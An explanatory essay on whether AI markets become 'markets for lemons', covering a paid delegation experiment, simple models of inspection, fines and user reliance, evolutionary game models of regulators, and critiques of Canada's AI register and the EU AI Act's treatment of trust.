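In what economists call a "market for lemons", buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small market of this kind for AI in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* and paid people for correct answers.

Each of 330 participants made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, were right 15 percent of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score. The score was an imperfect guide, because a third of the lemons scored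 as well as the good systems.

With six lemons, a system chosen at random has a 40 percent chance of being good and will give the right answer 45 percent of the time. That is worse than the 55 percent that the researchers expected people to manage alone. But six systems have high scores, and four of those are good, so someone who picks a high scorer will get the right answer 65 percent of the time, which is better than working alone.

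Participants used the scores to avoid lemons but did not delegate significantly more often. With three lemons, participants who saw the scores got about 1.2 more correct answers in every ten. With six lemons the gain was 0.8, and with nine it was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants without scores learned little from experience, although they found out after every decision whether the answer was right. With nine lemons, participants in the two groups still delegated about a third of their decisions.

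Another group facing nine lemons also saw a data quality score, which let them identify the one good system every time. They answered about three more questions in ten correctly than people without any scores. Yet they delegated only 58 percent of their decisions, although they would have earned more by delegating all of them. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust could explain this.

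If delegation is a measure of trust, the accuracy scores changed which systems people trusted but not how much they trusted AI overall. Without the scores, people would presumably trust AI about as much but rely on worse systems. A recruiter who leases hiring software is in a harder position than these participants, because nobody tells her after each rejection whether it was a mistake.

### When developers comply and users should rely on them

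The share of lemons was fixed in the experiment, but in a real market it depends partly on inspection. Developers have less reason to make safe products if they are unlikely to be caught making unsafe ones.

Suppose that following the safety rules costs a developer $1 million, and a developer caught breaking them pays a $15 million fine. If p is the chance of detection, breaking the rules costs p × $15 million on average. A developer that cares only about money will comply if this exceeds $1 million, so p must be greater than 1/15, or about 6.7 percent.

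Suppose a user gains 1 from relying on a safe system and loses 4 from relying on an unsafe one. If q is the chance that the system is safe, her average result from relying on it is q − 4(1 − q), or 5q − 4, so she should rely on it only if q is above 80 percent.

If every developer had the same costs, a cut in detection from 8 to 6 percent would turn them all from safe to unsafe. Real developers' costs vary, so the table assumes costs are spread evenly between zero and $2 million.

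| Chance of detection | Average cost of breaking the rules | Developers that comply | User's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | $1.8 million | 90% | +0.5 |
| 8% | $1.2 million | 60% | −1.0 |
| 6% | $0.9 million | 45% | −1.75 |

If inspectors cut detection from 12 to 6 percent, users who hear about it should lose trust and stop using these systems. The cut does the most harm to users who don't hear about it, because they still trust the systems and keep using them, expecting an average gain of 0.5 but getting an average loss of 1.75.

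A government could make up for fewer inspections with larger fines. In this example, a $30 million fine would bring compliance back to 90 percent even with detection at 6 percent. But legal limits on fines can rule this out. Under California's $1 million limit for frontier developers, a company that could save $1 million through a single violation would lose nothing even if it were certain to be caught. The $10 million fine that New York dropped from its RAISE Act would have deterred the same company if detection exceeded 10 percent. Actual compliance costs are unknown, and companies also fear lawsuits and bad publicity, which the calculation leaves out.

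### Models in which regulators and users adapt

In the inspection model, the chance of detection is fixed, but regulators decide how hard to look. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) includes that decision in a model based on evolutionary game theory. Users choose whether to trust AI, developers whether to make it safe, and regulators whether to enforce the rules. Members of each group gradually copy those in their group who are doing better, rather than calculating the best choice. With the costs and benefits used above, the model's equations give the same thresholds of 6.7 and 80 percent.

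The model's results depend on what regulators gain from enforcement. In the basic version they gain nothing, so they save money by not enforcing the rules, however large the fine for developers would be. If unsafe AI harms its users, the model settles into a state with no enforcement, no safe development and no trust. If unsafe AI is still somewhat useful, people adopt it anyway.

Alalawi and colleagues then tried rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers. In some simulations, this produced an endless cycle. Regulators caught offenders, so developers began to comply. With nobody left to catch, regulators no longer earned rewards, so they stopped enforcing the rules and unsafe products returned. Users trusted AI throughout the cycle, even when it was unsafe.

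The more reliable solution was to let users see regulators' reputations and withhold trust from AI overseen by bad regulators. Regulators earned money only when people adopted AI, so they had to enforce the rules to survive. This worked when enforcement was cheap, but failed when it cost more than regulators could earn.

The assumption about earnings fits a private auditor better than a government agency, whose budget does not depend on how many people use chatbots. In the model, users also know which regulators do their job, but most people in the 47-country survey did not know of any AI rule in their own country.

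In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at users. In their model, users deal with the same developer repeatedly, and trusting means checking less often. For example, a user might check every result until three in a row have been safe, then check only a quarter of the time. Checking can mean verifying a chatbot's answer or looking up how regulators audited the system.

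In one set of simulations, the penalty for unsafe AI was only a fifth of the cost of making it safe, so punishment alone could not deter developers. When checking took little effort, users checked enough that developers still made safe products. When it took more effort, safety rose and fell in cycles. When it took a great deal of effort, most users first adopted AI without checking it, developers exploited this by making unsafe products, and users then abandoned AI. Trust rose before it collapsed, so a survey taken at its peak would have made the market look healthy.

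Disclosure rules are therefore useful to users as well as regulators, because they make checking easier. Bashir and colleagues also found that widespread use of safe AI can be stable without user checks if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, so the danger arises when penalties are weak and checking is hard.

Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, modeled what happens after a scandal. In their model, trust in public-sector AI depends on people's original opinions, the opinions of those around them, and recent controversies, which can set off more. Whether a scandal fades or grows depends on how strongly people react to events and how long they remember them, not just on how much they trusted AI beforehand. A highly trusted system can therefore be less stable than a distrusted one. Lai and colleagues emphasize that a stable system may still be unfair.

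These models show what follows from a set of assumptions, but the researchers chose the numbers instead of estimating them from real markets. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) describes a similar game in which language models play users, developers and regulators. The game can show how AI agents respond to the incentives, but researchers would still need to test the predictions on people.

### Oversight that looks stronger than it is

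The label in the MyJob experiments raised trust in a fictional system that nobody had audited. That was a legitimate experimental method, but a careless certifier could have the same effect in a real market. In the inspection model, a convincing seal could persuade users that 90 percent of systems were safe when only 45 percent were. They would then be worse off than users who saw no seal and stayed away.

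Official transparency can also give an incomplete picture. In November 2025 Canada's government published its first federal AI register, which lists 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined the description of every system in *Bureaucratic Silences*. Departments use 86 percent of the systems internally for efficiency. The register gives details such as each system's main users, developer, data sources and capabilities, but it obscures how much discretion employees have, how they are trained and how they deal with uncertain results.

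Someone refused a benefit might learn from the register that the department uses AI, but she would have trouble finding out how much weight the official gave the AI's output or what she could challenge. Das and colleagues call this "visibility without contestability". By the five questions used earlier to judge a rule, the register lets outsiders learn more without giving them any more power to stop what the department does.

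The register is still better than having no government-wide list, and journalists or lawyers can use it to decide where to ask questions. Canada has separately required impact assessments for automated decision systems since 2019. Das and colleagues studied descriptions of the systems, not how departments use them, so an office could train its staff well without mentioning it. Their study shows how a register can make oversight look more complete than it is, but it did not measure trust or how many Canadians have that impression.

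The legal scholars Johann Laux and Sandra Wachter and the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argue that the EU's AI Act oversimplifies trust by treating AI as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. A regulator may reasonably accept some mistakes from a hiring tool because its benefits outweigh them. An applicant may still have good reason not to trust the tool, for example because the employer has treated people like her badly. They conclude that the EU may fail to create the trust it wants, and that people's trust may not match how trustworthy the systems are.

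In their review of AI ethics research, Mehrotra and colleagues found that the meaning of trustworthiness depends on who has the power to define it, and that researchers often favor technical precision over social and ethical questions. For example, a hiring tool could pass a test of accuracy and security without anyone asking whether applicants can appeal a rejection.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that a law needs requirements that someone can check, and that it is easier to check whether a system's risk is "acceptable" than whether the system deserves each person's trust. This is a good reason to regulate risk, but a weaker reason for the European Commission to promise the public that they can trust AI.

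### From less oversight to less trust

Cuts to oversight could reduce trust because people hear about the cuts, because AI systems fail more visibly, or because people lose the information they need to judge AI. The evidence is strongest for visible failures.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels for AI-generated images, cites earlier research in which people lost confidence faster after an algorithm made a wrong prediction than after a human forecaster made the same error. The study's own participants also had fragile trust in the labels when some labels were wrong. Certification may increase the loss of trust by raising expectations. The AI vendor OwnYourAI summarizes research in which unreliable performance damaged trust more when the system had been certified, though a vendor's summary is weak evidence.

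But people have to notice the failure. In another experiment, an AI system's advice got worse partway through, and participants reported more trust in it afterward. Telling people to stay skeptical and review each piece of advice made their performance worse. Cutting oversight can also hide failures, for example if companies no longer had to report driverless car crashes.

There is much less evidence that hearing about a cut in oversight lowers trust. The experiments on labels and safeguards tested adding protection to an AI system, not removing protection that people already had. The Belgian result suggests that many people would ignore the news, but people may react more strongly to losing a protection than to gaining one. In an experiment on AI in government, trust rose when people learned about gains in efficiency, then fell sharply when the structural risks became prominent. News of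 a cut might therefore lower trust if it made clear what people stood to lose. *Designing for trust*, by Leidorf-Tidå and König, uses an experiment to study which regulatory regimes citizens support, but people can support a strict regime without trusting AI more under it.

The effect of losing reliable information on people's choices is well measured. In the paid experiment, it led people to choose worse AI systems, but they delegated to AI about as often. Trust would probably fall later, once enough bad results became visible, as it did in the model with expensive checks. That could happen quickly with robotaxis, whose crashes make the news, but it might never happen with hiring tools, whose mistakes are much harder to see.
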